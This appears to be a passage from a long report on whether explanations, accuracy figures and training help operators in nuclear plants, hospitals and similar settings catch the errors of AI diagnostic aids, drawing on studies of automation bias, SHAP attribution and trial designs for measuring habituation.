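Nearly all of these experiments tested people working alone on short, repeated tasks. In 2025, Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues studied 14 teams in *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*. Each team had an anaesthesiologist and an anaesthetic nurse, who treated a simulated patient with malignant hyperthermia, a life-threatening reaction during general anaesthesia. Half the teams used a prototype decision aid. The researchers analysed videos of what the teams said and did as they worked towards a diagnosis.

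With the aid, teams reached decisions in more similar ways, and nurses had a larger part in the diagnosis. The aid also caused friction between two ways of thinking. Under pressure, experienced clinicians often recognise a pattern and act on it, which is fast but can lead them to settle on a diagnosis too early. A step-by-step aid pushes them to gather information and compare explanations.

The simple time budget leaves out that friction. An explanation may take only 15 seconds to read, but an expert who has already recognised the problem also has to stop and follow a different line of reasoning. The interruption is worthwhile only if the expert was about to make a mistake. More uniform decisions also have a drawback, because teams that follow the same aid in the same way may repeat its errors. The study had seven teams in each group and covered one type of emergency, so it is better evidence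 about how an aid can change teamwork than about how often the change helps patients.

A second person can also make more time for checking. In the invented leak, one operator could prepare to shut off the loop while the other examined the diagnosis. If half of the 20 seconds needed for acting is preparation, the crew has 50 seconds to decide instead of 40. That would be just enough for a fresh diagnosis, which takes 45 seconds.

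## Whether explanations of machine-learning diagnoses help operators

The software in the vehicle experiments could display its calculation because programmers had written it. Many newer diagnostic aids use neural networks, which learn to match plant readings to faults by adjusting many numerical weights to fit past examples. This leaves no rules to display, so developers have to explain a diagnosis with a second calculation that analyzes the network. Even an accurate explanation of the network may be a poor guide to the plant's condition.

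### How feature attribution works

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the readings that went into it. SHAP, a popular software package for this, uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its players. When the method is applied to a diagnostic aid, the sensors take the place of the players.

Suppose a network receives the pressure and flow balance in loop 2, and the sump level. It estimates a 10 per cent probability of a leak in loop 2 from typical values for all three, and 90 per cent from the actual readings. To divide the extra 80 percentage points among the sensors, the method gives the network actual readings for different combinations of sensors and typical values for the rest.

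| Actual readings supplied | Probability of a leak in loop 2 |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Pressure | 20% |
| Flow | 40% |
| Sump | 20% |
| Pressure and flow | 60% |
| Pressure and sump | 40% |
| Flow and sump | 60% |
| All three | 90% |

A sensor's credit depends on the order in which sensors are added. The pressure reading adds 10 percentage points if it comes first (from 10 to 20 per cent) but 30 if it comes last (from 60 to 90), so the method averages each sensor's contribution over every possible order.

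| Order of joining | Pressure | Flow | Sump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, flow, sump | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Pressure, sump, flow | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Flow, pressure, sump | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Flow, sump, pressure | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Sump, pressure, flow | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Sump, flow, pressure | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 20 | 40 | 20 |

The screen could then display "flow +40, pressure +20, sump +20" under the diagnosis. For *n* sensors, the value for sensor *i* is

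φ(*i*) = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S with *i*) − *v*(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other sensors, |S| is the number of sensors in the set, and *v* is the network's output when it has the actual readings from that set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sensors in S join before *i*. Ten sensors have more than 3.6 million orders, so the software often has to estimate.

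The result also depends on which readings developers treat as typical. If they compared the current readings with those from past leaks, for which the network gives 70 per cent on average, the contributions of the same three sensors would add up to only 20 percentage points, even though nothing in the plant had changed.

### Why a sensible attribution can accompany a wrong diagnosis

Now suppose that the flow sensor is faulty and the leak is really in loop 3, but the three readings are the same as before. The network again gives 90 per cent. The attribution is calculated only from the network and the readings, so it is again 40, 20 and 20. The display doesn't reveal the fault, but it shows how heavily the diagnosis depends on the flow sensor, which could help a crew member who already knows that the sensor has been drifting.

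Other errors might show up in the attributions. A network that has picked up an irrelevant pattern in its training data might base a leak diagnosis mostly on the temperature of a storeroom, and the crew would be right to be suspicious. How far this helps depends on how often wrong diagnoses come with odd attributions. Suppose an aid gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right, and its attributions look sensible for 85 of the right ones and eight of the wrong ones. A sensible attribution should then raise the crew's confidence only from 90 to about 91 per cent (85 out of 93). An odd attribution is a good reason to check, because two of the seven diagnoses with odd attributions are wrong, but checking only those seven would miss the other eight errors.

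A sensible list of reasons might easily make a crew much more confident in a diagnosis than is justified. An attribution display can therefore fail even when its calculations are correct.

### Diagnostic aids for nuclear plants

Developers of decision aids for nuclear plants have mostly worked on producing explanations and have seldom tested them on operators. In *Enhancing Nuclear Power Plant Safety and Reliability*, Najar and Wang (2024) trained neural networks to classify loss-of-coolant accidents as small, medium or large, using 44,639 records from a reactor simulator, each with ten readings. They preferred one network because it was smaller and faster, although its accuracy on test data was about 94 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for the alternative. The preferred network labelled 206 medium breaks as large.

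SHAP ranked steam-generator pressure as the most influential reading. Najar and Wang argue that this makes engineering sense, since a reactor that is losing coolant transfers heat less well and the steam-generator pressure rises. The ranking is some reassurance that the network isn't relying on an irrelevant signal. It could help operators recognise the network's 206 mistakes only if the attributions looked different in those cases, which the paper doesn't examine. Najar and Wang conclude that performance and transparency together establish operators' trust and so make plants safer, but no operators took part in the study.

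In a later paper, *Explainable AI Models for Enhancing Operator Reliability During Reactor Design-Based Accidents*, Najar and Wang (2026) classified accidents from the concentrations of radioactive substances, then used attributions to explain why the classifier had got some cases wrong. This is useful to a developer, but it starts from diagnoses already known to be wrong, and a crew has to find out whether a diagnosis is wrong. The reported findings are about the models' accuracy, speed and errors, and the paper again treats trust as a result of understanding.

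In *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, Shin and Lee try to warn the crew when a diagnosis may be unreliable. One network makes the diagnosis, a separate calculation works out how relevant each plant parameter was to it, and another model uses that pattern of relevance to assess whether the diagnosis is trustworthy. For example, this last model might learn that correct leak diagnoses nearly always draw on both flow and pressure, and rate a diagnosis based on flow alone as less trustworthy.

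This is a better use of attributions than asking a busy crew to judge them by eye. It can't catch the faulty flow sensor described above, because identical readings produce identical attributions and so the same rating. The rating is also a second verdict from a model whose workings the crew can't see, and in practice it is close to a confidence figure. In their abstract, Shin and Lee state that they aim to increase operators' trust, but they describe no test with operators.

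AIwire's *Argonne Leverages Generative AI to Empower Nuclear Plant Operators* describes a different approach, taken by engineers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Their diagnostic tool, PRO-AID, compares live readings with the values that models of the plant's components predict for normal operation, and converts any mismatches into probabilities for different faults. A rule-based program filters and checks the information passed between PRO-AID and a language model, which puts the result into ordinary English and answers questions about it.

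This system explains each diagnosis with the evidence used to reach it. If it diagnoses a leak because flow into a pipe exceeds flow out, it gives that mismatch as the explanation. The main risk is that the language model could paraphrase a sound diagnosis misleadingly, and the engineers warn that developers must constrain the model. They tried the system on a test loop for liquid-metal equipment, where it correctly diagnosed faulty sensors and explained what was wrong. They concluded that it can give operators explanations that are trustworthy and easy to understand, but AIwire reports no trial in which operators used them.

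The most careful attempt to start from the operator is a design that researchers at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea presented in July 2026. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, first listed what a crew has to work out before it opens a procedure for abnormal operation, such as whether the readings are valid, what might be causing them and how much time is left. They then gave each of these a place on one screen:

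- a yellow panel with the most likely diagnosis, which opens to show other candidates and the aid's confidence in each
- the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically
- a plant diagram that colours systems by how much they contributed to the diagnosis
- a table showing which of the procedure's entry conditions the plant currently meets, with a warning if a sensor seems faulty

Unlike attribution, the entry conditions in the last panel provide a check from outside the network, because human experts wrote them. The sensor warning addresses cases in which bad data produce a convincing diagnosis. Cho and Lee cite such cases, events unlike anything in the training data, and differences between simulators and real plants as reasons why nuclear operators can't simply accept such networks' diagnoses.

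Cho and Lee want to offer several candidate diagnoses instead of a single confirmed one, but the alternatives appear only when an operator selects the yellow panel. A hurried crew would see only one diagnosis, and students in the vehicle experiments asked for extra information on fewer than half of their missions. Cho and Lee say the layout reduces cognitive load and improves situational awareness, but they leave testing it with operators to future work.

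### Advice in a simulated chemical plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested machine-learning advice in a simulated control room. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, 47 participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults, including a failed nitrogen supply and an overheating reactor. All of them had on-screen procedures, and about half also had an AI panel that named the cause of the problem, showed the relevant steps and suggested exact settings.

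The settings came from reinforcement learning, in which software finds good actions by trial and error. Because nobody can tell why the software produces a particular value, Abbas and colleagues added a safeguard. They built a separate model from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations to calculate an acceptable range. The panel showed the software's exact value if it fell inside that range, and showed the range otherwise.

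People with the AI panel reacted faster, brought the plant back under control sooner and kept closer to the prescribed actions, but their plants ended up in about the same condition as everyone else's. When a second serious alarm came on top of the first, they found it hard to recover the plant and follow the suggested values precisely.

Two of the other results are difficult to interpret. The AI group scored lower on overall performance, even though the paper defines that score by recovery time, where the group did better. According to the abstract, the system increased situation awareness, but according to the results section, awareness was lower with it. Eye-tracking showed that people with the panel looked more at its suggestions than at the full procedures, which would fit the lower figure. The faster responses are probably real, but the experiment doesn't show that people understood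 the plant better.

The study also doesn't show whether participants would have noticed bad advice, because Abbas and colleagues treated the suggested settings as optimal and counted departures from them as errors. Participants who considered the AI more explainable scored higher on one measure of awareness, but everyone in the AI group had the same panel, so the difference may have come from the participants themselves. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which a support system for choosing nuclear procedures cut errors by 25 per cent among 32 graduate students. An average like that can hide what happens when the system occasionally picks the wrong procedure.

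### Nurses with right and misleading predictions

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment designed by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, the AI added nothing, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, annotations highlighting relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations.

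The researchers scored people by how well their ratings separated patients who were heading for an emergency from those who were not. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that nurses did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. The loss can exceed 100 per cent because nurses can end up rating emergencies lower than other patients. For example, if nurses working alone rated emergencies three points higher than other patients, a loss of 120 per cent would mean rating them 0.6 points lower.

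Adding annotations to the AI's prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo says that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect in both directions.

The algorithm was worst at some cases that nurses found easy on their own, so in principle each could have covered for the other. Instead, nurses who saw a misleading prediction got those easy cases wrong. Further analysis suggested that they could not reliably tell when the AI was right. The researchers think the prediction changed how the nurses saw the patient, even with the contrary evidence on the same screen, which is the anchoring that Endsley describes. They do not think the nurses were lazy or had consciously handed over the decision.

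This large experiment is a serious problem for the idea that an explanation will alert people to an aid's mistakes. But nearly all the participants were students, many with little clinical training, and they could not examine patients in person. The annotations also highlighted important facts about the patient without showing how much each one had affected the prediction, so the experiment isn't a direct test of attribution.

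In a small study, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings, then revised their work using suggestions from an AI. On average, they could not reliably tell the AI's correct marks from its incorrect ones. They were slightly more willing to reconsider their own marks when the suggestions came with explanations than when they didn't, so the explanations may have prompted some reflection without making their judgments more accurate.

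### When people know how accurate the aid is

Instead of explaining an aid's advice, designers could tell operators how good the aid is. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, found that this can make decisions worse. They trained 645 members of the public to look for a cancer in breast X-rays. Only 12 of the 200 images contained one. For most participants, a simulated aid drew a red box around suspicious areas, and it correctly marked 33, 67 or 83 per cent of the cancers. Half of these participants knew the figure.

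Knowing the figure did not change how many cancers people missed. It led to more false alarms with the two less accurate aids, but not with the most accurate one. Across all three aids, people who knew the figure were more willing to report a cancer and slightly worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

Kunar and colleagues suggest that the information made people trust the aid too much. This may be partly because the figure, though accurate, was easy to misread. It gave the share of cancers that the aid marked, but someone looking at a red box needs to know how likely the box is to contain a cancer. The two numbers were far apart because every version of the aid also drew boxes on 47 healthy images.

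| Share of cancers correctly marked | Correct boxes | Wrong boxes | Chance that a box marks a cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 4 | 51 | 7% |
| 67% | 8 | 49 | 14% |
| 83% | 10 | 48 | 17% |

Both explanations predict the most harm with the 83 per cent aid, but telling people that figure made no difference to their false alarms. Kunar and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that people ignored an aid once they knew it was poor. The comparison with the group that had no aid favours this. People who knew their aid was weak gave about as many false alarms as people with no aid, while those who had the 33 per cent aid without knowing its accuracy gave fewer. If so, the extra information removed a benefit of the aid but did not leave people worse off than working alone.

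The wording of the message may matter as much as the number. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, describe earlier work in which people searched more thoroughly and relied less on an aid when the experimenters presented it as fallible. These findings don't show how radiologists or reactor operators would respond. But a control-room display with the message "detects 83% of leaks" would be open to the same misreading, which designers could avoid by giving the share of leak warnings that turn out to be real.

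### Explanations that help and harm at once

An explanation might expose a model's errors but also make people less inclined to look for them. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects in an online experiment with 200 people. Participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from a machine-learning model. The model was 98 per cent accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to produce clear mistakes. About half of the participants also saw a SHAP explanation covering a few of each car's features. Nobody found out during the task whether their answers were right.

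The researchers counted how often people abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. They also used a questionnaire to measure how transparent and competent people thought the AI was, and how far they held it responsible for the decision. Then they estimated how these measures were related.

| Route from perceived transparency to following wrong advice | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
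| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent were less likely to follow its mistakes. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with following more of its mistakes. This second tendency was stronger, so overall they followed more of the AI's mistakes. They also let it correct more of their own mistakes, by nearly the same amount (+0.174), so they relied more on both its good and its bad advice.

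The responsibility route is a new idea in this debate and could matter in a control room, where a supervisor who can point to the aid's stated reasons may feel less need to find independent ones. The evidence for it is only moderate, because the experimenters assigned explanations at random but could not assign trust or responsibility. People who often follow advice may simply describe the AI as competent and responsible afterwards. The explanation also raised perceived transparency only modestly (0.192). Multiplying that by the total of 0.173 gives about 0.03, so this route would make very little difference to how often an explanation misled someone.

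### Testing the person and the AI together

Morey, Rayo and Woods recommend testing people and AI together on a range of difficult cases in which the AI's performance is strong, mediocre or poor, and reporting the results for each level separately. They have used this method, which they call Joint Activity Testing, since 2020. They conclude that testing the algorithm alone, or testing the team only when the algorithm does well, is not enough to judge an aid for safety-critical work.

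Their own figures show why they distrust averages. Suppose a very good prediction brings a gain of 60 per cent and a very misleading one a loss of 108 per cent. If every prediction were one or the other, nurses would still do better on average with the AI as long as fewer than about 36 per cent were misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average would therefore approve an aid that made its nurses reverse their judgement in one case out of five.

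Such tests need cases where the advice is clearly wrong, which researchers can prepare. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* used six simulated sepsis cases, written by three doctors, with safe or unsafe recommendations. Colleagues who tried out the cases agreed with the labels 93 per cent of the time. The approach is slow and expensive, as its inventors admit, and a team can test only the failures it thinks of. They also warn against fixing each failure and declaring the aid safe, since a fix can introduce new faults. They would prefer designers to help people recognise and recover from failures in general.

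Advocates of better explanations can answer that the nurse experiment tested a poor one. The red bar displayed a verdict so prominently that it competed with the evidence for attention. Without the bar, the annotations did less harm but also less good. Argonne's engineers argue that purely data-driven tools may not explain enough, and that a tool with the plant's physics built in can show which condition caused which. Cho and Lee would add rival diagnoses, entry conditions and a check on the sensors. These displays give a crew evidence about the plant, which an attribution alone doesn't, so there is good reason to expect them to work better.

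That answer is plausible, but it is a prediction about people, and the developers have so far tested only software. It is also consistent with the nurse researchers' conclusion, since designers would find out whether physics-based reasons or rival diagnoses help crews reject a wrong answer by testing crews and the software together.

### What nuclear regulators ask for

Nuclear regulators do not yet appear to have a specific test that an AI's explanations must pass. In 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which states that it represents neither requirements nor guidance.

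According to ONR's *New paper shares international principles for regulating AI in the nuclear sector* (2024), a summary from the British regulator, the paper covers human and organisational factors and how to manage a system according to the consequences of its failure and its level of autonomy. Level of autonomy could be a misleading criterion for diagnostic aids. An aid that only displays "coolant leak, loop 2" has almost no autonomy, yet the nurses' results suggest that a display can change a person's judgement almost as decisively as if it had made the decision. For such an aid, the consequences of failure ought to include what the crew would do after reading the display.

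In the United States, the firmer demand comes from older, more general federal rules, which require "state-of-the-art" human factors work for control rooms. NRC staff review that work. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, acknowledge that much of the basis for the NRC's guidance comes from other fields, such as aviation and defence, and that the agency runs simulator experiments to fill the gap. In the report's two experiments, people carried out emergency procedures with automation that either waited for consent or went ahead unless someone objected. More automation did not consistently reduce workload, and trust was about the same overall. Neither experiment varied how the automation explained a diagnosis, and research reports of this kind are not regulatory guidance.

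ONR also points out that developers could keep retraining an AI on new experience to improve it in service. A joint test would then apply only to the version the crews had used, and a regulator would have to decide how much an aid can change before crews must be tested with it again.

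## Whether experience and training remove the unfamiliarity

Most experiments with decision aids last a few hours, but a control-room crew might work with the leak-detection software for ten years. By then the crew could know how the software behaves so well that they hardly need to see its reasons, or they could have stopped checking it for mistakes.

Over years of use, a crew may come to understand a decision aid better but know less about the plant, so two opposing views of experience could both be right. The first is that unfamiliarity is a beginner's problem that practice removes. This applies mainly to how the aid behaves. An operator who has often seen the software wrongly report a leak during pump startup will doubt the next such report, even if the screen shows only the diagnosis. The second view is that long use of a good aid makes operators less able to catch its errors. As they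 come to trust the aid, they check the plant's current state less, and their skill at finding faults on their own fades without use.

### Meeting a failure in training

Wickens recommends that operators experience an aid's failures during training, before they encounter one at work. He calls this an inoculation against out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity (OOTLUF). The main evidence comes from the Berlin group that built the simulated spacecraft cabin.

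Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to use an aid that raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and listed what to do. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid handled all ten training faults correctly for half of the students, but gave the other half no alarm for two of the ten. After each training unit, the experimenters told this second group how well they had detected the faults.

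The students then worked for 100 minutes and met 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| Measure | Warned only | Warned, and met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings looked up per minute while the aid was silent | 14 | 19 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

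Students who had trained with faults that the automation missed did much better on the first such fault at work than students who had only been warned, but the warned students caught up after meeting one. The advantage of training is therefore that students first meet such a fault in a simulator, where overlooking it does no damage.

The training did not help students deal with wrong diagnoses. The two groups had equal error rates when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, but this is a weak test of the training, because by then the students who had only been warned had also worked through two missed faults. How much each group checked during the first nine faults is a fairer comparison, and both looked up only about 60 per cent of the readings they needed to check what the aid told them.

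Bahner and colleagues describe the reverse result from a 2006 experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Students trained this way later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they did not watch the cabin more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust only the function that failed. A crew that has practised with missed alarms may watch the gauges carefully on a quiet shift but still accept a diagnosis such as "coolant leak, loop 2" without checking it.

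Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published an experiment with 24 participants in 2008, which may be a fuller account of the same work. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21 per cent of those participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and people who had never experienced a failure tended to check less. Only about five participants made this error, so the experiment could hardly show whether training prevents it. In the second cabin experiment, which is better evidence on that question, students who had encountered one wrong diagnosis rarely followed another.

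These results support exposing crews to failures, provided that the training covers each thing the aid does. But an aid that misses two faults in ten during training looks far worse than one that misses one in 1,000 at work, so crews trained this way might reject good advice or spend too much time checking it. The experiments counted the aid errors people failed to catch, but not the correct diagnoses they rejected.

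### Why a warning teaches less

Both groups in the missed-fault experiment heard the same warning, so the warning alone was not enough. Citing research by Hertwig and Erev, Wickens holds that learning from experience is more robust than learning from description.

One likely reason is that a warning that "the aid may fail" applies equally to every diagnosis, so it gives a busy operator no reason to doubt the one on the screen. An operator who experiences a failure learns what one looks like and, if someone points it out afterwards, that they missed it. A more specific description of the aid might work better than a general warning. For example, telling students what the ship-steering aid took into account may have helped them accept its more surprising advice.

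People also misjudge what they will do. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes cockpit research in which pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert did so in the simulator. An operator who has been warned that the automation can be wrong may sincerely intend to check every diagnosis and never discover that they don't.

Ordinary experience would correct this if failures were common enough. Suppose the leak software is wrong once in 1,000 diagnoses and an operator sees ten diagnoses a year for 30 years. The chance of meeting at least one wrong diagnosis is

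1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

About three operators in four would retire without seeing an error by the aid. If the errors come in two equally common kinds, such as those from a faulty flow sensor and those from a misread valve, only about one operator in 50 would see both. A record without errors is also weak evidence that the aid is reliable. Even if the aid were wrong once in 100 diagnoses, about one operator in 20 would see 300 correct ones in a row.

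A simulator avoids this problem because trainers can schedule as many failures as they like, though only of kinds they have thought of. Even then, training seems to reduce the problem rather than remove it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from being biased towards an aid's advice. This is compatible with the Berlin results, since repeating a task with a working aid differs from practising with a failing one, and some trained students still made the error.

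The content of crews' training may therefore matter more than its length. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, after the system misidentified the aircraft. According to a later analysis cited by Stein, the shootdowns resulted from unwarranted trust in the system and training that put too little emphasis on independently checking its identifications.

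### Whether long use breeds complacency

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, describe a feedback loop in which correct advice raises the operator's trust, so the operator checks less. When nothing bad happens as a result, the operator checks even less. A failure starts a loop in the opposite direction.

Their data, apparently from the second cabin experiment, support only part of this. Trust rose with correct advice, but checking did not measurably decline over the two hours. Students were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct advice. Bahner and colleagues also found no decline in checking over nine faults.

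This is evidence against complacency developing quickly, but two hours is weak evidence about what happens over ten years, and the students knew they were in an experiment and had just been told to check. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* suggests that workload may matter as well as time. It reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices.

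Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute in Washington, describes a slower version of the problem, in which specialists who review nuclear safety documents over months or years may come to treat an AI's silence as proof that nothing is wrong. An aid that is right 95 per cent of the time might then do the most harm after people have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Having several reviewers may not help, because each can assume that someone else has checked. The argument is plausible and fits the feedback loop, but Stein draws it from studies of other kinds of work and acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear review.

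Stein also reports that experts are generally less prone than novices to follow wrong advice. That gives the practice view some support, though knowing the work well is different from having used an aid for a long time. A doctor with 20 years' experience can still be a beginner with a new diagnostic aid.

### Skill after the aid is gone

Long use could also leave operators unable to manage without the automation. Stein mentions Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged. The crew's attempts to recover did not fit the situation. Several things went wrong, and an autopilot does more than advise, so the crash is weak evidence of how quickly diagnostic skill fades.

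Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at several centres where they had been exposed to AI during colonoscopies. The study's title refers to a "deskilling risk". Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite it as a source of the growing concern about lost skills, but describe the evidence of such losses as nascent. The colonoscopy study was observational, so it cannot by itself rule out the effects of other changes when AI was introduced, such as in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload.

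Students in the first cabin experiment did not become worse at diagnosis after working with an aid, but skills learned that week may not have had time to fade. The Swedish turbine operators who described losing their skills had years to lose them, but nobody measured the loss.

### Measuring an aid over repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi propose separating these effects by comparing people who make the same kind of decision at the same time but have different histories of using the aid. The figures below, for crews using the leak software, are invented.

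| Crews | Months 1 and 2 | Month 3 | Right diagnoses in month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never aided | No aid | No aid | 80% |
| Newly aided | No aid | Aid | 92% |
| Always aided | Aid | Aid | 86% |
| Aid removed | Aid | No aid | 74% |

Four comparisons follow:

- The global effect compares always aided with never aided: 86 − 80 = +6 points.
- The immediate effect compares newly aided with never aided: 92 − 80 = +12.
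- The habituation effect compares always aided with newly aided: 86 − 92 = −6.
- The skilling effect compares aid removed with never aided: 74 − 80 = −6.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. The habituation effect should be positive if practice removes unfamiliarity, and negative if long use makes operators complacent. If operators also lose skill, the skilling effect should be negative too.

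An experiment that gives new users the aid for a single session would show a benefit close to 12 points here, twice what the plant would get by the third month. Testing experienced users with and without the aid would also overstate the benefit at 12 points (86 versus 74), because the crews had become worse at working alone.

Wang and Baiocchi do not object to short experiments as such. Their criticism is of trials that ignore what people have already been exposed to, especially those that show the aid on a random selection of each person's decisions. Suppose an aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and constant use would eventually make people agree with it 20 percentage points more often. If a trial shows the aid on only half of the decisions, agreement grows by only ten points. In their model of growing automation bias, the trial then misstates the benefit, in the long run, by

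−(1 − *p*)(2*μ* − 1)*β* = −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08

where *p* is the share of decisions with the aid, *μ* is the aid's accuracy and *β* is the eventual rise in agreement. The trial would make the aid look eight points less helpful than it really was. If people instead learned to ignore the aid after seeing its errors, the same kind of trial would make it look too helpful.

Growing bias makes the aid more helpful in the model because most of the advice is right and people are assumed to agree more with all advice, right or wrong. They would also follow wrong advice 20 points more often, which could matter far more in a nuclear plant. An experiment on repeated use therefore needs to score decisions on right and wrong advice separately, or a dangerous kind of habituation could look like an improvement.

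Few trials measure habituation. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice published between January 2023 and June 2026. In all of them, at least some people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 examined whether its effect changed with use or lasted after it was removed. The median participant made 28 decisions.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial, which randomly assigns people to have the aid throughout, never have it, start using it at different times, or stop at different times. Each period contains people with all four histories. They also suggest interviews, since researchers cannot tell from the figures alone whether people have become too trusting or have begun to ignore the aid. If habituation proves harmful, refresher training might help, or the designers could offer advice only on cases where people need it. If the aid is harmful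 at first and helpful later, people could get through the early period in realistic practice sessions.

The design would be difficult to use in control rooms. It has twice as many patterns of use as time periods, so a year divided into months would need at least 24 crews, one for each pattern, whereas Halden's experiment with automated procedures had eight crews. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, the design needed at least about 175 people to estimate the average benefit more accurately than the simpler trial when habituation was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. Crews at one plant also talk to each other, so the experimenters might have to assign whole plants, rather than individual crews, to each pattern. Hospitals are a more realistic place to start because they have many more doctors making many more decisions.

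### Operators as handlers

If some aids will always be opaque, operators might learn to work with them as people work with dogs. Wood (2026) proposes this in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, mainly for military AI but also with medicine in mind. A dog's reasoning is hidden and it sometimes disobeys, but a good handler can often sense when it is about to misbehave. Wood wants people to see themselves as handlers of an AI system rather than its users, and to take responsibility for what it does.

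Wood's strongest argument is that "the key is not transparency, but rather familiarity." An owner may trust a pet more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Pilots and tank commanders come to feel that something is wrong with a machine before they can say what. Familiarity has an important advantage over explanations, because a hurried operator can use a well-trained hunch without reading anything.

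He thinks handlers need more than ordinary use to gain this familiarity. They should take part while developers are training the system, learn what data it uses, see its mistakes and try to trick or break it. After it enters service, they should help investigate its failures and have a say in its retraining. For the leak software, operators might spend weeks at a simulator testing it with drifting sensors and half-open valves until they knew which ones caused errors.

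What a crew learns about the software in familiar conditions may not hold in new ones. A crew that knows how it behaves at full power may know little about what it will do after the plant replaces its pumps. Wood accepts this objection, but replies that people who really know a system also know they can't be sure of it in new conditions. That would help if crews could recognise when conditions were new, but a faulty sensor can make an unfamiliar situation look like an ordinary leak, and then nothing would prompt them to doubt the software.

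The comparison with dogs has limits, several of which Wood points out. Fear or excitement can make a dog misbehave, and a handler can often see it coming. An AI system may fail because of a programming error or bad training data, possibly with no visible warning. Copies of the system can also make the same mistake in many places at once. Wood notes that owners who know their pets well are not always better at predicting the animals' behavior, and that people need some technical knowledge too. This weakens his main argument, because a handler who trusts a system without being able to predict its errors is complacent.

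Wood reports no experiment, so the proposal rests on the analogy and its fit with other evidence. The part about trying to break the system fits best, because it would give operators experience of the kind of failures that helped the Berlin students. The part about gut feelings is harder to accept for a good diagnostic aid. People can learn to sense errors only if they see enough of them and later find out that they were errors, and a reliable aid makes very few in normal use.
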